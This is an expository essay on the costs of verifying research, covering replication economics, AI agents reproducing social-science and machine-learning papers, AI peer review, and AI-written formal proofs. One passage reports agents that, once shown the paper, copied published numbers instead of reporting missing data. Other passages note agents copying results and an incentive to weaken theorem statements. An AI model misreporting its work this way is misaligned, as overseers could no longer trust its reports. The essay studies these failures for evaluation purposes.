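But suppose that every real effect is a correlation of 0.10 and each replication has 545 participants, the median in SCORE. A replication would then detect a real effect only about 65% of the time, and the same 49% success rate would mean that about 75% of the claims were true. The actual share could easily lie between these two figures, since some real effects are surely larger than 0.10. "True" here means only that there is an effect in the claimed direction. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation in an outcome and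 a correlation of 0.10 explains 1%, so a true finding can still be useless to somebody who wanted the larger effect.

Under the same assumptions, a successful replication should change our confidence in a claim much more than a failed one. If a claim starts at a probability of 50%, a success raises it to about 96%, but a failure lowers it only to about 27%. The replication showed no significant effect for about 40% of papers and a significant effect in the opposite direction for about 10%. An opposite effect is much stronger evidence that the original claim was wrong.

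A replication can also fail because it tests something slightly different from the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, which the researchers may not know.

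The sample may also not represent current research. SCORE's teams replicated the studies that were feasible with their time and money, so very expensive ones may be missing. All the papers date from 2009 to 2018, and Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, points out that the open-science movement only gained momentum around 2015. More recent papers may replicate more often, but SCORE can't show whether they do.

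Still, the effect was smaller in the replication for four fifths of these papers, so a reader who took a paper's effect size at face value would usually have expected too much.

### When a replication is worth more than a new study

Money spent on replication could have paid for new research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares the two in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025). In its model, a replication is valuable because it stops other scientists from building on a false result:

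return = chance of overturning the study × wasted papers avoided × cost of a paper ÷ cost of the replication

A return of 1 means the replication is as useful as spending the same money on new research. IFP estimates that a new biomedical paper costs about $300,000, because a typical NIH grant of $2.4 million produces about eight papers. It estimates that a replication costs $75,000, which is the cancer project's average plus an allowance for costs the average left out.

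A typical biomedical paper receives 50 citations in its first 15 years, about 39 of them more than three years after publication. IFP assumes that a failed replication reduces citations by 10% in the first year and by 35% after a few years. Most citations have little influence on the paper that contains them. About 2% refer to work that motivated the whole project, and IFP counts each of these as 85% of a paper. Another 7.5% refer to a major influence, and each counts as 25%. The average citation therefore represents about 0.036 of a paper.

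IFP's answer for this case implies that a failed replication prevents about 10 citations, or 0.36 of a paper. If there is an 11% chance that the study is unreliable, the expected saving is 0.11 × 0.36 × $300,000, or about $12,000. Spending $75,000 to save $12,000 gives a return of 0.16. The model gives much higher returns for papers that are more influential and more doubtful:

| Citations over 15 years | Chance that the study is unreliable | Expected saving | Return |
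|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | $12,000 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 20% | $102,000 | 1.36 |
| 600 | 33% | $583,000 | 7.77 |

IFP estimates that replication would have a return above 1.5 for about 7% of NIH-funded papers. Replicating that 7% would cost $675 million a year, or 1.4% of the agency's budget. At his confirmation hearing for health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested spending at least 20% of the budget on replication.

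To get these returns, a funder has to choose the right papers while they are still new. It seems possible to predict, at least roughly, which ones will hold up. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters predicted replication outcomes correctly 76% and 78% of the time, while three automated systems were not consistently effective. *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* (Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens, 2025) relies on those two facts about a study, which anyone can look up. When IFP published its model, the NIH took its replication proposals from the researchers who had done the original study, who have little reason to nominate their weakest results.

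In the model, the return on a replication depends heavily on timing. For the paper with 200 citations, waiting until six years after publication lowers the return from 1.36 to 0.71. Stuart Buck, in *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, objects that a paper can stay influential after its citations fall, because scientists start citing the later papers that built on it. His example is a 2006 Alzheimer's paper, probably fraudulent, that has more than 3,600 citations. Jordan Dworkin, who wrote the IFP report, replied that the model gives a return of 9 for replicating that paper after ten years but 59 after three. He also argued that one failed replication has little effect once hundreds of studies rest on a finding. Another of Buck's examples supports Dworkin's argument: a 1975 psychology paper, "The Illusion of Control", still gets about 200 citations a year, while a 2021 replication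 that contradicted it, with over 10,800 participants, got 42 in four years.

Buck also questions whether scientists will always respond so weakly to a failed replication. The NIH could add replication results to the original paper's page in PubMed, its database of medical research, or mark down grant applicants who cite a study but not its failed replication. In the model, getting scientists to respond twice as strongly would be worth as much as halving the price of a replication. Dworkin agreed that the reduction could be larger than 35%.

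The model also leaves out some benefits and harms of replication. It assigns no value to confirming a finding, although a successful replication can raise a claim's probability a great deal. It does not count the patients whom a false finding might harm. It also leaves out replications that fail even though the finding is true, which could drive scientists away from useful work.

The most disputed number is the 11% chance that a typical study is unreliable. It comes from 110 Institute for Replication reports, in which reproductions and robustness checks overturned about 3.5% of papers and substantially weakened another 16.5%. IFP counted each weakened paper as half. A reader named Alex objected in the comments on the Good Science Project newsletter that these checks collected no new data, and that about half of findings fail when someone does. Using 50% instead of 11% raises the return on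 a paper with 200 citations from 0.75 to 3.4. Dworkin answered that failing to replicate is not the same as being wrong, and that a typical paper, with 50 citations, would still have a return of only about 0.7. The SCORE figures partly support both. By the calculation above, between a quarter and a half of the claims were false, well above 11%, though SCORE covers social science, not biomedicine.

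IFP also based its 11% estimate of unreliability on reproductions and robustness checks, but its $75,000 cost is the price of a laboratory replication. A check that takes one researcher 13 days would cost about $8,000. If it saves $12,000 on a typical paper, it returns about $1.50 for every dollar spent, even without singling out important papers, provided that the original researchers have shared their data and other scientists take a failed robustness check as seriously as a failed replication.

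## Can AI agents check published research more cheaply?

A person checking a paper spends most of the 13 days at a computer, downloading the original researchers' files, getting old code to run, comparing the output with the published tables and then trying other analyses. An AI agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and act on the results, can now do much of this work. How much money that saves depends on what else the check requires.

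### Rerunning the original code

Rerunning someone else's code is often hard. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual obstacles in social science. One script may need a file that another script creates, with no note about which to run first. A script may look for data in a folder that exists only on the author's computer, or show a graph on screen without saving it. Fixing these problems takes more patience than scientific judgement, but together they can take a lot of work. The Institute for Replication's check of 110 papers involved 347 researchers.

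Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, automated the job for political science. In their system, Anthropic's language model Claude directs the work and ordinary programs do the arithmetic. The system finds the link to the replication files in the paper, downloads them, corrects the file paths and runs every script, recording each regression coefficient (the number that expresses an estimated effect). When a script crashes, Claude uses the error message to choose among recovery steps that the researchers wrote in advance. A separate stage extracts every coefficient from the paper's regression tables, rounds the code's coefficients to the same number of decimal places and pairs the two sets one to one. A pair counts as a match only if the two numbers are identical. If too few match, the system attempts up to three repairs before recording a verdict.

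Fixed code, not Claude, calculates every estimate. The code gives the same output every time and leaves a log that a person can inspect, whereas a model that could alter the analysis might reach the published number by some other route. However, a published coefficient of 0.03 could match an unrelated 0.03 by luck, especially when the code runs hundreds of regressions, and the system does not require the standard errors to match.

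The system checked one of the papers, about polling stations and vote buying in Colombia, in less than four minutes. It ran 25 scripts and matched 31 of the 35 published coefficients. The other four needed survey data that the replication files could not include.

Xu and Yang ran the system on 384 papers from three leading journals, eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. It found no replication files for 109 papers and could not test another 24 because their data were restricted. Of the remaining 251 papers, it fully reproduced 237, or 94.4%. The median time for a paper with files was under ten minutes, mostly spent downloading the files and running the code, and the slowest took about an hour. The rate of reproduction may be lower on unfamiliar papers, because the researchers kept adding rules as new kinds of failure appeared.

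They also used it to extend an earlier study of 67 papers that rely on instrumental variables, a method for estimating causes from non-experimental data. The earlier study took about four years by hand, while the system processed 92 papers in days. But the files for 12 of the original 67 papers had disappeared from the public archives, and the researchers could test those papers only because the earlier study's team had kept copies.

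### What the journals' rules changed

In 2014 the three journals joined 24 others in promising to require that authors deposit their data in a public archive. Xu and Yang compared papers from before and after each journal's change, weighting their sample to represent everything the journals published:

| Journal | New rules from | Fully reproducible before | Fully reproducible after |
|---|---|---|---|
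| *American Journal of Political Science* | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| *Journal of Politics* | 2015 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 2016 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| All three | | 29.6% | 79.8% |

The same system checked the old papers and the new ones, so better AI cannot explain the rise. Habits and software also changed over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison is uncertain, but the improvement closely followed each journal's own timetable. Xu and Yang attribute most of it to journals running the code before publication or paying someone else to. The *American Journal of Political Science* began doing this in 2015 and has the highest rate.

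### Human teams with and without ChatGPT

An experiment with older models produced much less favourable results. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT for the reasoning and could not read the article or the code themselves.

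| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% is a poor guide to current agents. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the teams had to upload files to a chat window and pass its instructions along. Brodeur and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two newer agents on 221 questions about the results of 54 papers. Apart from ten questions with missing data or code, all the questions were about results that people had already reproduced three times. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and answered every question correctly for 78.0% of the papers. Codex,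 running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often failed to install missing software or correct a file path.

The result for the AI-assisted teams is harder to dismiss. They reproduced results no more often and no faster than the teams without AI, although members said afterwards that ChatGPT had sped up their work. They also found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could affect a paper's claims. People may look less closely at code once a tool has summarised it, but the experiment cannot establish why the teams found fewer errors. The newer tests of agents mostly measure whether agents can reproduce the published numbers, so they don't show whether better models would have helped these teams find as many errors as the teams without AI.

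A person can do a bare reproduction fairly cheaply. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per paper across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 at the American Economic Association. At those prices, paying people to check the 384 political science papers would have cost between $140,000 and $288,000. An agent can save most of that, but a reader worried about mistakes in the code has to pay for a different kind of check.

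### When the agent can see the answer

A successful reproduction is good evidence only if the checker would have reported a failure. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the ten questions that nobody could answer from the files. The correct response was to report that data or code was missing. Both agents did so every time when they had only the files. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. When the agents were wrong, they tended to take the expected number from the paper.

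The researchers also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. An honest supervisor might give the same instruction. Codex's score fell to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, so its score dropped because it saw the paper, and the instruction made no clear difference. Ten questions with three attempts each are too few to rank the two agents.

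Still, false reports of the published number could greatly weaken the evidence. If an agent reports that number for 95% of the results that the files can reproduce and for 37% of those that they cannot, its report has a likelihood ratio of 2.6, which would raise a 50% chance that a result is reproducible to only 72%.

Hiding the paper removes this risk but also withholds useful information. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of questions without the paper and 12.2% with it. It would probably be better to give the agent a description of the methods without the results, then have a fixed program compare its results with the published ones.

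### Rewriting the analysis from the paper

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used that arrangement for a harder check, in which agents had to write the analysis code from scratch. In early trials the agents often copied the published results, so the researchers gave them only a description of the methods, the original data and the tables with every number blanked out. Writing new code can expose a coding mistake that rerunning the original would repeat.

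The test covered 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced, and four models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. The best combination of model and program was GPT-5.4 with OpenCode. It got the direction of the effect right for 91% of coefficients, and more than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals. The worst combination got 75% of the directions right, not far above the 68% that an agent would get by always guessing a positive effect. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent never produced, about 14% of the total for the best combination.

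A mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohler and colleagues used another AI model to diagnose the causes, and the most common diagnosis was that the paper described its methods incompletely or inaccurately. One paper did not mention that its data coded Democrats as 200, and Claude Code used 100. People who audited a sample of these diagnoses confirmed only 33 of 49. Results also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the same agent on the same paper again, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients they compared differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. So one failed rewrite is weak evidence against a paper. Several rewrites that agree with each other but not with the paper would be a good reason to read the original code.

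Machine learning papers can be harder still to check, because the agent may have to train a model. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on one result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Where researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. Without the trained model the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time they were allowed, so time was not the main obstacle. The longest limit was 96 hours on a high-end chip, which would cost $192 at the rate *RECLAIM* assumes.

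These rates probably understate what agents can do. The four models tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work.

### Trying the other reasonable analyses

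Any analysis involves choices, such as which observations to drop and how to measure the outcome, and many have more than one defensible answer. A multiverse analysis runs the reasonable combinations of these choices and counts how often the conclusion holds. Studying the choices with human analysts can take a lot of labor: one finance project, which gave 164 teams the same data and the same six hypotheses, took about 27 person-years.

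Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, first copied that project with 150 Claude Code agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, for $1,558. The agents disagreed much as people do. For example, trading volume in an American stock fund rose 6.1% a year if an agent measured it in dollars but fell 4.6% a year if it counted shares. But all 150 fitted the same type of trend line, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have influenced their choices.

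Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mainly because they switched to the methods those reports used. Such agreement adds almost no evidence, because the agents' conclusions are no longer independent.

Gao and Xiao therefore stopped asking many agents the same question and divided the work. One agent lists the choices in the analysis. A second uses fixed rules to rate each option as valid, questionable or invalid, before there are any estimates that could influence the rating. A third writes code to run the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. The checks caught, among other things, an invalid statistical test that would have produced plausible numbers.

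This system produced 1,755 estimates when applied to ten non-experimental studies from a leading management journal. Each paper cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time. The median cost is less than 1% of the $8,000 estimated for a human check, although the human teams also looked for coding errors.

All ten papers passed the reproduction step. For nine of them, most of the alternative analyses gave a main effect in the published direction. But the main result stayed statistically significant in more than half of the alternatives for only two papers, and in none for another two. These results can't be fairly compared with the human teams' checks, in which 72% of estimates stayed significant, because the agents combined many changes at once and often applied a stricter significance test, and Gao and Xiao did not pick all ten papers at random.

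For three papers, the second agent rated the main choice in the published analysis as invalid. The choice may be a serious flaw, or the rating may be wrong, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating the output as a verdict. Somebody who knows the field has to decide which it is. One day of that person's time, at the $600 assumed earlier, costs more than ten times as much as the agents did.

### Reading a manuscript for errors

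All of these checks need the original data. Without it, a checker can still read the paper and look for mistakes, and an AI model can do that for less than a dollar.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them at about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, caught 57 at about $50 a paper. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

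Litvak did not measure false alarms, and checking them could cost far more than running the AI. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, of which only about seven concerned planted errors. Some of the others were probably real problems in the original papers, but a person has to check which. At five minutes a comment, checking takes more than four hours per paper and costs about $320, assuming $600 for an eight-hour day. Pooling comments from several systems makes the list longer.

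Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They ran each AI system on these papers and on clean copies, to measure false alarms as well as errors found. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The best system on those papers was Skepthical, which the researchers had built themselves and which found 70.6%. It downloads and reads the works a paper cites, which helped it catch 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the main source of false positives was complaints about mathematics.

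Whether such a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common errors are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and a checker catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It raises 98 false alarms, so 84% of its flags are wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, shows that at the same 2% rate of fabrication, more than 19 out of 20 flags from some tools would be false.

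Planted errors can also make a tool look better than it is. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes an automatic checker that caught 67 of 68 planted errors, all broken citations or cross-references, with no false alarms. The researchers then ran its full set of checks on real papers and had Claude Sonnet review 379 of the resulting flags. Sonnet judged only 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false ones arose because the software failed to find genuine references in a database. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that errors planted by AI may also be the kind that AI easily notices.

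Tests on naturally occurring errors are therefore especially useful. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science. An author who ran such a check before submitting would have had a good chance of catching the mistake for very little money, and is also best placed to dismiss a false alarm quickly.

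### New data still costs what it did

Agents are much worse at finding new data for a replication than at analysing it. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) gave agents 19 claims that human teams had already tried to replicate in SCORE. The claims all came from observational studies, chosen so that suitable data already existed online. The models were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, all now several generations old.

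GPT-5 scored 96 out of 100 for running the analysis once it had the data. When it had to search for the data itself, it found at least one of the human team's sources for 63% of the claims, but all of them for only three of the 19 claims (16%). Most of the links it returned were wrong. With the right data supplied, its final verdict matched the human team's on 15 of the 19 claims. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched on 14, although GPT-5 got all five of the less common verdicts right.

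Newer models can probably search better, but they cannot find files that nobody has posted. Missing or restricted data accounted for 133 of the 147 political science papers that Xu and Yang could not fully reproduce, so a perfect agent would have raised their total from 237 papers to only 251 out of 384. If every author had posted usable data and the system had kept its 94.4% success rate, the total would have been about 363. Some of those authors could not legally publish their data. Xu and Yang suggest letting outsiders run code on secure computers that hold it, which would mean paying for the computers and for staff to decide on access.

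Studies of people also have a minimum cost. Detecting a correlation of 0.10, the median in SCORE's replications, takes 780 people. Surveying them at Pew's $11 per survey would cost about $8,600, even if an agent wrote the questionnaire and analysed the answers for free.

Agents can save the least on laboratory work. In the cancer biology project, the experiments alone took an average of 90 weeks, so a typical replication would still have taken nearly two years if agents had done everything else instantly. Agents cannot make mice or cell cultures grow faster, and they cannot supply antibodies, cell lines or other reagents. These materials probably account for much of the $30,500 that the project spent per completed experiment.

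Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, met the same limit when they set groups of agents to work on whole research topics. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers expect to need at least several months to review this work. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which have not been run. Laboratories in which robots run experiments chosen by an algorithm could eventually make such tests cheaper, but the reagents would still cost money.

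## Why has AI made mathematical proofs and software guarantees cheaper to check?

A reader can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, without experiments or surveys, but checking can still take years. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the first version had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. By November 2026 a computer had checked every step.

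In formal verification, somebody writes a proof in a language so exact that a small program can test each step. The hard part has always been writing the proof.

### How a proof checker works

Lean and Rocq are two widely used proof checkers. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add_odd hb
```

In words, the sum of two odd numbers is even. The first brackets declare that a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The next two give the assumptions that a is odd, named ha, and that b is odd, named hb. The claim comes after the colon and the proof after the ":=". The proof is one step, which applies add_odd, a result in Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib.

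add_odd requires proofs that two numbers are odd. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, confirms that ha and hb are those proofs, and that applying add_odd to them gives exactly the claim after the colon. If the author had claimed that the sum was odd, the claim would not match the result and the kernel would reject the theorem. The kernel checks add_odd in the same way, from simpler results, and so on down to definitions and three standard axioms, statements that Lean's users accept without proof.

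A reader therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reduces the review to checking whether the proof passed and whether the statement is the intended one. An author can still cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but Lean can list the axioms that any theorem uses. The kernel could also have a bug, so Anthropic ran its largest proof through a second kernel written by other people.

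This suits AI unusually well because a language model can produce a thousand wrong proofs and do little harm. The kernel rejects them, and the model can try again. The agents that reran economists' code could report a published number that the files did not support, but an agent cannot get a theorem past the kernel by repeating its conclusion. False statements almost never pass, so one successful check has a very large likelihood ratio.

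### The price of a formal proof

Until recently, people had to write all those small steps themselves. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a historical rate of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, a thousand pages would take about 23 person-years and cost $3 million at the $600 a day assumed earlier.

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on thousands of pages of earlier work. His own paper is 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to check it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. In September 2026, a group of Claude agents finished a Lean version of the whole argument, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine.

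According to Anthropic, the September project used about 6 billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, not counting the cost of the text the agents read. That is a lot for one theorem, but much less than people would have charged.

Formalising old mathematics can also uncover mistakes. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no person had fully understood. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

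Hickey's paper has the most careful published accounts. Over 37 days he directed a small team of Claude agents that wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean, mostly formal versions of known theorems about prime numbers. He metered the last 4.86 days:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 28.07 million |
| Lines of Lean added | 56,951 |
| Hickey's own time | 37 hours 21 minutes |

Hickey reports 376 tokens per line, although dividing total tokens by total lines gives about 490. The Fermat project used about 460 per line. At the prices assumed above, Hickey's tokens would cost about $700 and Hickey's time about $2,800, so even here the person's time costs more.

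These figures cover only one period, after the main theorems were finished, and Hickey is a specialist in formal methods. He used flat-rate subscriptions and says he cannot calculate a dollar cost per theorem from his records. He also withdrew an earlier estimate of how much verification adds to the cost of a project, because it varied by a factor of 52 between runs.

### Guarantees about software

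A program is a mathematical object too, so people can prove things about what it does. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a working day per line, or about $2.6 million in total. Few companies would pay that for ordinary software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called formal verification "a bit of a fringe pursuit" but forecast that AI would make it mainstream.

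In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests such libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing catches many bugs but cannot try every input, since there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of just 20 bytes.

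The researchers turned each test into a theorem that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks. They total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

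The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says, whereas the library proofs establish only that the tested code won't crash, so a program that returns the wrong answer would pass. Some projects prove more than this. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, such as the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation. They worked on the machine code of the unmodified program.

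For the Signal proofs, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines that nobody has to read. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. If an expert could review 100 of these lines an hour, reviewing them all would take 260 hours and cost about $20,000.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

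Those trusted lines matter because the kernel has no access to what the author meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give a neat example from a test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the step like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
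```

The translation makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of this theorem. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the original step is correct.

Formal translations often compile but mean something different from the original statement. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. So at least roughly a third of the statements that compiled meant something else. An agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to make the statement easier. Hickey forbade his agents to weaken a statement to prove it, and the Signal team accepted proofs only of specifications it had already approved.

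A faithful statement can still guarantee less than it seems to. The blog post *who watches the watchers* discusses a verified compression program with a theorem that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original. The same theorem could hold for a program that leaves every file unchanged or makes every file larger.

How much people still have to read depends on the claim. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Mathlib already contained a statement that Anthropic could compare with its own. The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026, are harder to check. The theorem is that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, has no efficient formula of a certain kind. Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* notes that both proofs have Lean versions. A reader still has to check that the definitions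 of "efficient" and "permanent" are the usual ones, but this takes far less work than following the proof. For software, the statement can be thousands of lines long.

### Does the model match the real system?

A proof about software also depends on a model of the computer that runs it. The library proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor that behaves as the model describes, and that it loads no libraries while running. Most real programs break at least one of these assumptions.

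Customers may take "formally verified" to mean "free of bugs" even when a team has verified only parts of a system. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Seven months later, Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) described a bug in the system and explained that the verification had established strong properties for only certain parts of it.

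AI can widen the gap between a formal model and the real program if it writes the model as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude's model closely followed the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd uses. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real program.

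Hickey's records suggest that most of the remaining mistakes are outside the proofs. Over two weeks, his agents and their checks logged about 255 errors, including outdated citations and overly broad claims, but no incorrect proof entered the record. He also used the agents to design a computer chip, but only about a third of its memory elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and the proof does not cover semiconductor physics.

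### Understanding and credit

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, about a third of them with formal proofs. One of the results proved in Lean was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

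Mathematicians used to gain understanding by checking proofs, because a referee could hardly confirm a proof without following it. With a kernel, people can know a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this emphasis on results. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm the field by using famous problems as benchmarks.

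A Lean file doesn't provide understanding, though AI may make understanding easier to get. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of a proof claimed, it pieced together an answer from all over the paper. People also failed to understand some proofs long before AI, such as the classification of the finite simple groups. But someone still has to want the explanation enough to work for it, and Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

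A computer had checked OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but the proof still needed expert judgement. It established that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, so a reader has to decide whether the formal definition captures what physicists mean by the theory. OpenAI released the proof on October 26, 2026, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. That is very quick for half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each.

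The committee also said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relied. A kernel cannot check this, because a formal proof lists every result it uses but not who had the idea first. Priority now also depends on speed. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own because they heard rumours of an AI proof.

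### Why a proof checker cannot settle an empirical claim

A kernel establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. This is most of what a reader of pure mathematics wants, because the assumptions are axioms and definitions that mathematicians already share. The assumptions behind an empirical claim include its data, which is the expensive part.

Someone could write a formal theorem stating that the ten-year survival figure from the melanoma trial CheckMate 067 is correct if the patients' records are accurate. A kernel could check the calculation almost instantly, but it could not check whether the hospital recorded a death correctly or whether a patient who stopped answering letters was still alive.

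The same limit appears in software whenever a proof has to refer to something outside it. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. Because this is an experiment rather than a proof, its conclusion is only as general as the programs they tried.

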